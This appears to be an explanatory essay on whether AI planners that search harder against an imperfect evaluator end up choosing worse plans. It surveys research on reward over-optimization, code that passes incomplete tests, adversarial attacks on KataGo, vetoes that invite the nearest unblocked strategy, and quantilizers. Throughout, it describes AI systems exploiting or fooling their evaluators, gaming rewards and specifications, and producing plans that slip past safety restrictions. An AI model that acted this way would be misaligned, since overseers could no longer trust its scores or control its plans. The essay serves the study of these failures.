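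Turner conceded that the argument had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but he added that major religions have presumably evolved to spread from mind to mind without anyone designing them to. The religion example somewhat weakens his own reply, because if ideas compete for believers, the persuasive ones will spread even when everybody involved is sincere. The same kind of competition could occur in a group of AI systems that exchange ideas.

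The number of people also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that one new idea in ten million is a dangerous ideology and that a person seriously considers 1,000 new ideas in a lifetime. Each person would have a one in 10,000 chance of ever coming across such an ideology, but a country of 50 million people would come across one about 5,000 times. Wei Dai suspected that an AI would have to do as much searching as a whole society to be as capable as one, and would then be about as likely to run into dangerous thoughts. The AI might be more likely than a society to run into them if it tried to find better plans than people can, or if dangerous thoughts are more common among unfamiliar ideas.

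The examples show that people with limited minds and ordinary motives can lead themselves badly astray, but not how often this would happen to an agent that understood its own weaknesses better than people do. Nobody in the exchange had counted how often people arrive at harmful beliefs by themselves, and the historical record covers disastrous ideas far better than harmless ones.

Several participants in the forum discussion drew the opposite lesson from human experience. They argued that a clever enough argument could probably overturn a person's goals and values, but people manage because they don't go looking for one. One participant imagined a genie that writes a 30,000-word book, perfectly designed to convince its reader that it contains the solution to AI alignment. The book would probably convince its reader even though it probably wouldn't contain the solution. People are safe from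 it mainly because no such genie exists. Wei Dai asked whether a mind that thinks far more than any person would eventually write such a book for itself.

Another human example comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, had compared the problem to the movement, and Wei Dai extended the comparison to its funders. They read many more proposals than an ordinary member does, and some applicants may be trying to mislead them. As far as Wei Dai knew, nobody had called the funders' task hopeless because it amounts to an argmax against an evaluator. People recognize the danger and try to make the funders' judgment harder to fool.

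Turner didn't accept the comparison. The funders should be careful, because the world already contains people who want status and power. But someone designing a charitable system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with agents whose only aim is a high rating from the funders, especially if the agents could become intelligent enough to work out exactly how the funders reach their ratings. At best such a system wastes effort, and at worst it "blows up".

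That answer is sensible if the designer can choose the applicants' motives. Wei Dai's point still applies if the designer can't choose them reliably, or if sincere applicants also send in proposals that look much better than they are. A funder who reads 1,000 honest proposals and pays for the ten most impressive will still favor the overrated ones. Funders still do useful work, which suggests that an evaluator can be worth having even if it can be fooled, though funders are judging proposals from people roughly as intelligent as themselves.

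### Would a wider search win?

Wei Dai had also argued that an AI that searches harder should win a fair competition. This would matter even if everyone agreed that narrow searches are safer, because a safety method that requires a narrow search would protect only the companies willing to fall behind.

Turner's reply that argmax wastes computation is strong against literal exhaustive search, which would never finish, but weaker against an efficient search. The river program needed only 100 evaluations. It used no extra computation to look for loopholes, and it moved the pipes because doing so scored best.

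The commenter who described the blue diamonds made a similar point about planners that calculate the best choice from a few small tables instead of listing every plan. The commenter couldn't see how to make this method faster while also removing the adversarial plans, and thought removing them would only make the program more complicated.

Another reader asked Turner why a wider search couldn't make up for its drawbacks by finding more good options. Turner answered that an agent with the right motives could search just as widely among plans that make sense. He also said that once someone has supplied the evaluator, an agent that only wants high ratings and an agent that cares about the goal itself should need about the same amount of computing power. The extra work falls to the designers, who have to make the evaluator hard to fool. But a company in a hurry can skip that work, so it won't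 necessarily slow the company down.

Competition may reward the wider search even when it is the worse choice on average. In the reflective planner's example, a search of 1,000 plans did best, and a search of 10,000 did worse because about one search in a hundred ended with an adversarial plan. Suppose two companies each make fifty decisions, one using the narrower search and the other the wider one. The second company has about a 60% chance of avoiding adversarial plans in all fifty. If it does, its plans will be worth about 0.6 more per decision than its rival's. It will therefore probably finish ahead, and its customers will have no reason to think it took a foolish risk. If the harm from an adversarial plan falls mostly on other people, the company may stay ahead even after choosing one.

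Another commenter made the more practical objection that advising people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans would work only if planning were not very useful, or if everyone could be persuaded to do without it. Otherwise, somebody has to find out how to get the benefits of planning without the dangers. Turner said that he did not want to give up planning and objected only to designs that create needless problems. He had no proposal, he said, for capturing the benefits of search without the risks. An agent like value-child would still be deadly if its values were bad.

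### Learning which thoughts are safe

If every capable agent has to search widely, it needs some protection from the dangerous plans it finds. Wei Dai proposed working out what correct reasoning is, so that people and their AI systems could safely think any thought and evaluate any plan. Wei Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people can make progress in it. A more modest goal would be to understand systematically which thoughts and plans are dangerous to consider.

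The modest goal is close to what a reflective planner needs. The man who became violent in one vacation home could stay away from it because he knew where it was. Similarly, a planner with a good theory of dangerous thoughts could identify many thoughts to avoid, including some it had never had. Without a theory, it has to learn from its own mistakes, and it may not survive some of them. Turner expects a capable agent to work much of this out for itself, while Wei Dai would like people to understand it first.

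Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, discusses whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial decisions about the long-run future, and whether the systems' philosophical and strategic judgment is bound to lag behind their abilities in programming, mathematics and science. On the critics' view, such a lag would be a serious problem. As a planner's technical abilities grow, its generator can produce more powerful and less familiar plans, which an evaluator with poor judgment is more likely to overrate.

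The work may also be hard for social reasons. Wei Dai thinks that morality is in large part a competition for status, and that people avoid saying so because talking about status tends to lower their own. If he is right, people who want to learn which ideas are dangerous would have to examine the beliefs that earn them respect, which they have an incentive to avoid.

One skeptic suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and that people just make it up from their instincts and surroundings. Then there would be no correct method for an AI to discover. Another commenter thought this made the work more urgent, because people couldn't leave the question to a more intelligent machine and would need to decide which ways of thinking they endorse before handing over any decisions.

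## Do machines that search more choose worse?

The dispute over limited planners has relied mostly on thought experiments, invented figures and human cases that nobody has counted. But researchers in translation, chatbots and games have measured what happens when a program searches more with the same imperfect evaluator. Extra search helped some programs and ruined the output of others.

### The most probable translation is often blank

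A neural translation program assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. It estimates how likely each word is to come next and multiplies these estimates. The program is supposed to output the most probable translation, so the translations are the plans and the probability is the evaluator. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word parts, there are more possible twenty-word translations than atoms in the observable universe. Programs therefore use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the most probable few, often ten, at each step.

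When such a program translates badly, it is natural to blame the narrow search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, checked this by finding the translation that really was the most probable. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could drop any unfinished translation that was already less probable than the best finished one. This let it search the whole space without listing every translation. They tested it on 2,169 English sentences and scored the German output with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100:

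| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Blank translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one candidate | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Keeps ten candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exhaustive | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation had no words in it at all.

Suppose the program gives each word of a good twenty-word translation a 50% chance. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1 in a million, so a blank with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is about ten times as probable. Beam search misses the blank because its first step compares the end-of-sentence marker with single words, at least ten of which are more probable. Longer sentences make the problem worse, since every extra word lowers the probability of a full translation. For almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens, the blank was the most probable output.

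The evaluator's error had gone unnoticed because the search was narrow. Quality starts to fall well before the search is exhaustive. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes another test of English-to-German translation in which BLEU peaked when the program kept ten candidates. It fell when the program kept more, because the translations became too short.

Banning blank translations didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the original, many of the translations that exhaustive search chose were still less than half its length. But when they fixed the length to match the beam search output, exhaustive search did as well as beam search, with a BLEU score of 37.0 on the sentences they could test. Fixing it to the length of the human translation raised the score to 37.9. So the evaluator was good at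 comparing translations of the same length, but its bias toward short ones was enough to ruin the unrestricted search.

### Larger models and perfect models

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran the same kind of exhaustive search on language models with 7 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as their translation model had. They gave each model 1,000 instructions. The most probable response from LLaMA, a general-purpose model, was blank for 70.7% of them. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. Some of the other most probable responses just repeated the instruction. LLaMA's sensible responses mostly answered factual questions with a single right answer.

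Better training reduces the problem, but even a model that predicts text perfectly may have it. Yoshida and colleagues imagine that there are 2^100 equally good ways to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and that the training data occasionally contains one of ten bad outputs instead. As with the essays praising a company, each good abstract has a tiny probability. The most probable output will therefore be a bad one if bad outputs make up more than about 8 in 10^30 of the data. If they make up one in a trillion, searching for the most probable abstract will always return a bad one, even though drawing an abstract at random from the perfect model would almost never produce one.

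In this example, the model's probabilities are correct. The mistake is to treat the probability of a text as a measure of its quality, so more accurate predictions don't help.

More search can also improve the output. Suppose people write 100-word stories and have a 1 in 10 chance of misspelling each word. A perfect model of their writing will make about ten mistakes per story, and only about one story in 38,000 will have none. But the most probable story has no mistakes, because each word's correct spelling is more likely than any misspelling. Search removes faults that take many different forms, as these misspellings do, but it finds faults that keep recurring in the same form.

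These failures, such as blank translations, were useless but mostly harmless and easy to spot. They fit Turner's guess that the top-scoring plan would probably be garbage better than they fit the more elaborate story in which that plan builds a dangerous AI. But the evaluator in these experiments scored the text itself and didn't predict what would happen if someone acted on it, so a high score didn't depend on having any effect on the world.

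### Picking the best of many answers

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to improve a chatbot. The program draws n answers from a language model, scores them with a reward model, and outputs the one with the highest score. This is close to the small search that Armstrong and others recommended, with the language model as the plan generator.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled by the large one, and used the small models to choose among answers. As a small model chose from more answers, its score for the chosen answer kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell.

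They measured the amount of search by the divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the average gain in gold reward is

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. They chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

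The divergence grows so slowly with n that the decline after the peak is gradual. Suppose the peak is at n = 100. The formula then gives:

| Answers drawn | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 5 million | about 0% |

The last two rows are outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested. Within that range, a program that draws ten times too many answers loses little quality but wastes a lot of computation.

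If the reward model's errors had been normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the gold reward would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues think it fell because heavy selection favored answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point, and so favor answers that are far too long. They also found that a larger language model, which wrote better answers to begin with, didn't exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. This is mildly reassuring, since the critics of limited planners expect more capable generators to produce more dangerous plans, but the experiment compared only two sizes.

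### Where the peak comes from

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) later worked out part of the mathematics for a reward model whose average squared error is ε² on ordinary answers. As with rare traps, keeping one of n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely. The average squared error on the chosen answers is therefore at most nε², so the average error is at most ε√n. On a quality scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for 100 draws. For 10,000 draws it is 1, the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing even for a reward model that is nearly always right.

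Drawing more answers also makes it more likely that a good one is among them. The best n balances the two effects and grows roughly like (1/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the error to an eighth justifies about four times as many draws. This is a worst-case calculation, but Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow like √n in some cases.

In their experiments, a small language model called Phi-3-Mini answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), questions from mathematics and chemistry exams (MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH). Four reward models each chose the best of 8,192 answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with drawing a single answer:

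| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The same search made answers worse with the weakest reward model but much better with the stronger ones. On GSM8K, searching with the weakest reward model raised accuracy at first and lowered it only as the search grew. The fall on MMLU is within the margin of error. The failures in this experiment were wrong answers to exam questions.

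*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that average true quality changes direction at most once as n increases, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the theorem is true, it would make a planner's job much easier, because an observed fall in quality would mean the planner had passed the peak.

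But they state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose that an answer scoring higher than a fraction u of all answers has a true quality of u − u^10 + 0.5u^100. Quality then rises with the score for most answers, drops sharply near the top, and partly recovers at the very top. The average quality of the chosen answer is 0.41 with one draw, 0.53 with three, 0.31 with 55 and 0.46 with 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That may often be true, but a planner would have to check it among the highest-scoring answers, where the planner has the fewest examples.

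Khalaf and colleagues also show that a small flaw in an evaluator can make a longer search choose worse. They drew 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the score so that, only near the top, a higher score meant lower quality. If this misleading region is the top 5% of answers, a search of 14 answers has about an even chance of choosing from it, and a search of 50 has a 92% chance. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons and applied them to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. In some runs, quality rose and then fell as the search grew. In others, the reward model was misleading from the start, and it was best not to search at all.

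The most recent experiments measure how far the peak moves when the evaluator learns from more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the highest achievable gain grows like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. In the paper's simplest model, M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normally distributed values is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only about a third.

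They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model. Their theory also implies that the number of answers worth drawing grows as a power of the amount of data. A designer who improves the evaluator can therefore usefully search many more answers, but gets only slightly better ones.

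### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Many programs use a checker that accepts or rejects each attempt. A programming assistant, for example, can keep writing code until something passes a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how well this works when the tests are incomplete. They had language models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in a standard collection, checked them with the collection's original tests, and then ran a much more thorough set of tests on the solutions that passed.

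Some of these solutions were wrong. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they used only whole numbers. Weaker models produced such false positives at a higher rate. As a result, several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited tries.

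Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this limit. Let a be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. If the program picks at random among the attempts that pass, its chance of success after N attempts is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Suppose a program is right 10% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Then a = 0.1 and s = 0.145. The chance of success is 55% after ten attempts and levels off at 69% by 100. By then the program has almost certainly produced a right answer, but the checker can't distinguish it from the wrong ones that passed.

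The formula's value never falls as N grows, so on this measure extra search can waste effort but can't reduce success. Extra search can do harm, though, if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right solution 1 point and subtracted points for each wrong one that passed. When a wrong solution lost 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even with no penalty for making an attempt. When the penalty for wrong solutions was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

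On any single problem, each further attempt has the same chance of succeeding or doing harm as the first, so it is best either to keep going until an answer passes or never to start. Stopping after a few attempts can be best when the program faces a mix of easy and hard problems. Suppose it solves half of the problems 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, with the same checker as before, and loses 4 points for each wrong answer that passes. The average score per problem is 0.11 with one or two attempts, 0.07 with three and −0.34 with ten. After a few attempts the program has solved most of the easy problems, and most answers that pass after that are wrong answers to the hard ones.

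Iyengar describes a large gap of this kind on MATH. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, can produce at least one right answer for 98% of the problems if it tries often enough. When the program outputs the most common answer, its accuracy stays near 43%.

Adding more checkers may not help, because checkers often make the same mistakes. On a set of 500 MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight language models that Iyengar used as judges. Suppose each judge accepts a certain wrong answer 70% of the time and a right answer 90% of the time. A majority vote of many such judges will nearly always accept both answers, so the vote no longer helps to separate right from wrong. Iyengar found that adding judges to a majority vote can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Real judges met the condition for this on the MATH problems but not on a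 set of science questions.

These failures are more serious than a blank translation because they look like successes. A program that passes its tests but has a subtle bug may go into use, and in some settings the bug could be a security hole. The models made ordinary mistakes, and the search kept going until it found some that the tests didn't catch. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the models wrote harmful code on purpose.

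### Looking further ahead with a faulty model

A planner can also search more by looking further ahead. It then has less to guess about what happens after the point where it stops looking, but it relies more on its step-by-step predictions. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, and one wrong step makes all the later ones wrong, a six-step prediction is right 74% of the time and a twenty-step one 36% of the time.

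*HaM-World* (2026) tested this trade-off with a planner that had learned a model of its surroundings. The planner imagined sequences of actions, carried out the start of the best one, observed the result and planned again. On four control tasks, it performed best when it looked between 6 and 14 steps ahead. Looking 20 steps ahead instead of its usual six improved its results on only one task, Cartpole, which involves controlling a pole attached to a cart. On the other three, its results fell by 9% to 86%, even though it used three to five times as much computation.

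The planner may have been choosing sequences whose outcomes it overestimated. Longer sequences are also harder to search, so it may have found worse ones. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a planner with a faulty model can do worse by looking further ahead, even when it corrects itself after every action.

Improving the model's short-range predictions may not fix this. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an attempt to reproduce earlier results on a navigation task, compared three versions of a predictive model. The version that best predicted the next step was the worst for planning a long route, possibly because its sharper predictions led the planner to commit to extreme movements. But the versions also differed in how much recent history they used, and three versions are too few to tell which difference mattered.

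In both studies the failures were clumsy control or a missed destination.

### More search for a Go player

In one example, from the board game Go, an opponent looks for the errors. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. One part of its neural network suggests moves and another estimates who will win. KataGo can play the suggested move immediately or first search through ways the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

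*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, using 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, although even human amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. When KataGo searched with eight visits per move, the attacker won 88% of the time using one search method and 15% using another.

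*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested newer attacks on programs that searched more. The three attackers still had high win rates when they used 600 visits and the defender used 512, but giving the defender more visits reduced those rates sharply. The researchers then cut the attackers' search and left the defender at 512 visits, to check whether the attackers were winning only because they searched more than the defender. The attackers won between 55% and 91% of their games with 64 visits, and between 13% and 29% with no search.

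So a defender with 512 visits can still lose to an opponent that doesn't search, if the opponent has learned where the defender makes mistakes. But more search clearly helped the defender. The rules of Go determine exactly what position follows each move, and a game ends with an exact score. As KataGo looks further ahead, it can replace some of its guesses with evaluations of later positions that are easier to judge. The planner in *HaM-World* had no exact rules, so looking further ahead meant relying on more of its own predictions.

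### When extra search pays

The effect of extra search depends heavily on whether it brings new information about what the planner really wants:

| Case | What the extra search adds | What happens to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Exact consequences of moves | Rises, but some attacks still work |
| Code with incomplete tests | More attempts, same tests | Levels off; falls if wrong answers are costly |
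| Best-of-n | More answers, same reward model | Rises with a good reward model; may peak and slowly fall |
| Control with a learned model | More predicted steps | Usually peaks, then falls |
| Translation | More candidates, same probabilities | Peaks early, then collapses |

Whether quality declines slowly or collapses depends largely on how the program reaches the bad option. If a blank translation has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a program that draws ten translations at random will almost never draw a blank one. But Stahlberg and Byrne's exhaustive search tries the end-of-sentence marker first, so the blank is the first complete translation it evaluates. The blank's rarity under random sampling didn't keep this search from reaching it, because the search visits candidates in a different order. This supports the critics' point about guided searches.

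The results also support something Turner and Foster hoped for, since nobody had to identify every bad translation to discover that keeping ten candidates works well. Iyengar developed a method that uses a small sample of problems with known answers to estimate how often the generator and checker are right, then divides the computation between them based on those estimates. On new problems, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice, while every fixed rule he compared it with lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. A reflective planner could use a similar method to choose how much to search, but it would need reliable answers for the sample, and the new problems would have to resemble those in the sample.

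### From exam questions to open-ended plans

A person can spot a blank translation or a wrong sum and discard it, but open-ended plans may be harder to judge, and someone may discover the mistake only after carrying the plan out. None of these experiments let a program act on its best-scoring plan in the wider world. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their results to cover programs that deliberately manipulate an evaluator, because their models weren't capable of it. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that are.

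The searches were also small compared with the plan spaces in Turner and Baker's argument. In their realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues scored about 10 million answers. If one answer in a billion were a disaster, there would be only about a 1% chance that those 10 million included one. Disasters that do occur can also have little effect on average quality. If a program chose a plan worth −100 once in every 10,000 decisions, the average would fall by just 0.01. An experiment could easily miss that drop, even though one such plan could be very serious in a power station.

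Several of the best-of-n experiments measured true quality with a second reward model, called the gold model. If the gold model and the smaller reward model overrate the same kind of answer, the experiment counts the error as an improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can also differ from what people actually want, which their setup can't detect.

The result also depends on how bad an uninformed choice is assumed to be. Aouad and colleagues use mathematics similar to that of Marklund and colleagues, but they find a limit on the agent's gains rather than a catastrophe. In their model, an answer the agent knows nothing about is on average as good as an ordinary answer from the language model, so a badly informed choice does little harm. Marklund and colleagues assume that most outcomes are far worse than the present world. Experiments on translations or exam questions cannot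 show which assumption is closer to the truth for a machine that can rebuild a city's river system.

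## Can designers close off the dangerous plans?

Turner and Foster would let the planner decide where not to search. Designers can also impose restrictions from outside, as Stahlberg and Byrne did when they fixed the length of the translations. Many proposed restrictions work less well, because the search finds bad plans that they still allow.

### Vetoes and their neighbors

The simplest restriction is a veto, in which a detector gives the lowest possible score to any plan that looks suspicious. Turner and Baker objected that the detector would also have to be right about every plan.

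But a detector has an easier job in one respect, because it is allowed to reject sound plans. Someone gathering mushrooms can throw away every kind they don't recognize without knowing which are poisonous. A detector also helps a small search a great deal. Suppose one plan in a million is adversarial and the detector catches 999 out of 1,000 of these. If a planner draws 100 plans at random, only about one search in 10 million will include an adversarial plan that the detector misses. A search of 10^20 plans, however, includes about 10^14 adversarial plans, and about 10^11 of them get past the detector. If they outscore the sound plans, an argmax planner will choose one of them.

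Plans that get past a veto often resemble the ones it blocks. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, an online reference on alignment theory, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points from any plan in which it does that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug the penalties don't cover. After further patches, it considers paying people to administer heroin and advertising the drug. Eventually it goes back to taking out the garbage and the problem seems solved, until it becomes capable enough to think of altering people's brains directly.

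Suppose heroin scores 1,000, another drug 990 and telling jokes 50. If the penalty lowers heroin's score to 900, the AI chooses the other drug, because the scoring rule still rewards the same kind of happiness and the other drug produces it in a slightly different way. The patched system may behave well for a long time, because the next loophole doesn't matter until the AI can think of it.

According to Arbital, this problem is likely only where there are too many similar options for anyone to check. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who bans the center square can look at the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent. Chess has far too many positions for that, but winning is exactly defined, so designers don't have to keep patching the program's definition of good play. There are also too many ways of making people happy to check them all, and happiness has no exact definition.

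One commenter on the article agreed that such patches wouldn't work but doubted that sensible people would build a system that depended on them. The reply was that advanced agents would probably still maximize something over a large space of options, which is enough to cause the problem.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* raises the possibility that an AI could learn the general lesson behind its patches. A person told not to hand out heroin or cocaine would hardly need a separate rule about morphine. Arbital argues that people generalize this easily because they already share the values behind the rule. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary, and a few labeled examples leave most of it undetermined.

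### Could a rule cover all the bad plans?

A reader asked Turner why designers couldn't describe the adversarial plans and forbid them. The forbidden set could include other plans too, as long as it contained every adversarial plan and left out enough useful ones.

Turner answered that if a plan contains an adversary, such as an AI built to persuade the evaluator, that adversary will try to get around whatever rule the designers write. He was most confident of this when people want plans they couldn't produce themselves but might be able to check. He added that alignment researchers had spent more than ten years looking for a working rule without success.

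The reader thought this was weak evidence, because any discovery is something people had previously failed to find, and very few researchers had worked on this one. The reader wanted to know whether Turner believed that no clean description existed, or only that people wouldn't find one in time.

Turner didn't settle whether designers can close off the dangerous plans, and his argument about adversaries doesn't settle it either. Some rules are so exact that no adversary can argue around them, such as "No plan may have more than three steps", because anyone can count the steps. But rules this exact usually restrict a plan's form, while the harm lies in its consequences. A rule against "plans that mislead the evaluator" does address the harm, but applying it takes the same judgment that the plan may have fooled. An exact rule is easy to find if it may exclude almost every plan, so the dispute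 is about how much useful planning would be left.

### Approved lists

Designers can allow only actions they have approved, instead of banning bad plans. Arbital recommends something like this. In the river example, the city could let its program choose, for each of 20 factories, between installing a filter, shortening the working day and doing nothing. That leaves about 3.5 billion plans, and none of them moves a waste pipe, so the program can search them all without finding that loophole.

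Restricting what a system may do works well when people understand the available actions. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the example of software that manages a data center's workload and may do as it likes within limits its designers consider safe. They think the method becomes less reliable when there are many ways to achieve the same result. For instance, a computer assistant forbidden to delete files could still overwrite one with blanks.

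Approved actions can also combine into something nobody approved. Allowing a program to type any letter of the alphabet doesn't make every message harmless. Designers can approve whole plans instead, but they have to think of the plans first. The city's program might discover a surprisingly good combination of filters and shorter days, but it could never propose a new kind of filter. With the safest lists, designers give up the good plans that people could not have specified, which Turner and his critics both wanted from a planner.

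### Asking for a plan that is good enough

Satisficing accepts any plan whose score reaches a threshold the designer sets, without restricting which plans are possible. It is appealing because a planner with a modest target doesn't need the extreme plans that exploit the evaluator's largest errors.

However, the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the planner finds. Even an argmax planner meets the requirement, because the highest-scoring plan passes any threshold that some plan can pass. Suppose moving a factory's pipe improves the predicted readings by 10 points, a filter improves them by 8, and the other options improve them by less. If the city accepts any plan worth at least 160 points, 20 filters are enough. But the program described earlier works through the factories in order and takes the best option for each, so it moves 16 pipes, reaches 160 points and stops.

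A higher target makes matters worse. No honest plan can earn 180 points, so every plan that reaches that target moves at least ten pipes. The city may not realize this, because it doesn't know which part of the score is wrong.

Turner considered choosing at random among the plans that meet the threshold, but he thought that if the threshold is high, many of them might still involve building a dangerous AI. He also considered an evaluator whose scores run only from 0 to 1. Some good plans could then score 1, but he expected many bad ones to do so too. A satisficer therefore needs more information about the plans than whether their scores meet the threshold.

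### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer to supply this missing information. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the kind of accident the quantilizer is meant to prevent, in which a system told to make money on the stock market maximizes its winnings whether or not this causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of ordinary plans, such as plans people might produce. It ranks them by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks a random plan from the best 1%. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an argmax planner over the plans in the base distribution.

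Let D(a) be the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The plans in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. All other plans get zero, apart from any that straddle the cutoff, which get a partial share. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan a.

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

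expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under D.

If bad plans make up one in a million of the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one at most once in 10,000 choices. This holds however high the bad plans score, and the designer doesn't have to know which plans are bad. If the scores of ordinary plans follow a standard normal distribution, different values of q give these results:

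| Fraction q | Average score of the chosen plan | Greatest possible chance of a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4.9 | No limit |

Drawing 100 plans and keeping the best has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but its average score is slightly lower, at 2.5. Taylor showed that no method with the same guarantee can do better than a quantilizer. A method that chose some plan with probability above D(a)/q would break the guarantee if that plan were the only harmful one. So the best method gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

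### When the guarantee holds

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what the guarantee assumes. He wrote a plan's true value as its score plus a part that the score leaves out. If that part is never positive, and ordinary plans lose k points to it on average, a quantilizer loses at most k/q. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.01, that is 1 point.

The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be a large benefit as well as a large harm. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. These cancel out, so people's plans look harmless on average, but the top-scoring 1% could all come from the harmful half. Carey proved that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee. Taylor had raised a similar worry that ordinary actions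 may have enormous unseen long-run consequences.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which maximizing the score led to bad behavior. A car stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish line, a one-legged robot leaned forward and fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on the best human demonstrations did better than the maximizers on all three. A cautious designer would naturally compare them with plain imitation, and those results were mixed. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. This is the opposite of the pattern expected from the theory, since only the pinball task met the conditions for the guarantee.

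### Ordinary plans and long sequences

A quantilizer's safety and usefulness depend on its base distribution. Turner doubted that a uniform distribution over all possible plans would work for any q, and Armstrong's worlds show the difficulty. If only one plan in 10^100 is good, q has to be about that small for the quantilizer to be useful, and the guarantee then doesn't rule out even extremely rare bad plans.

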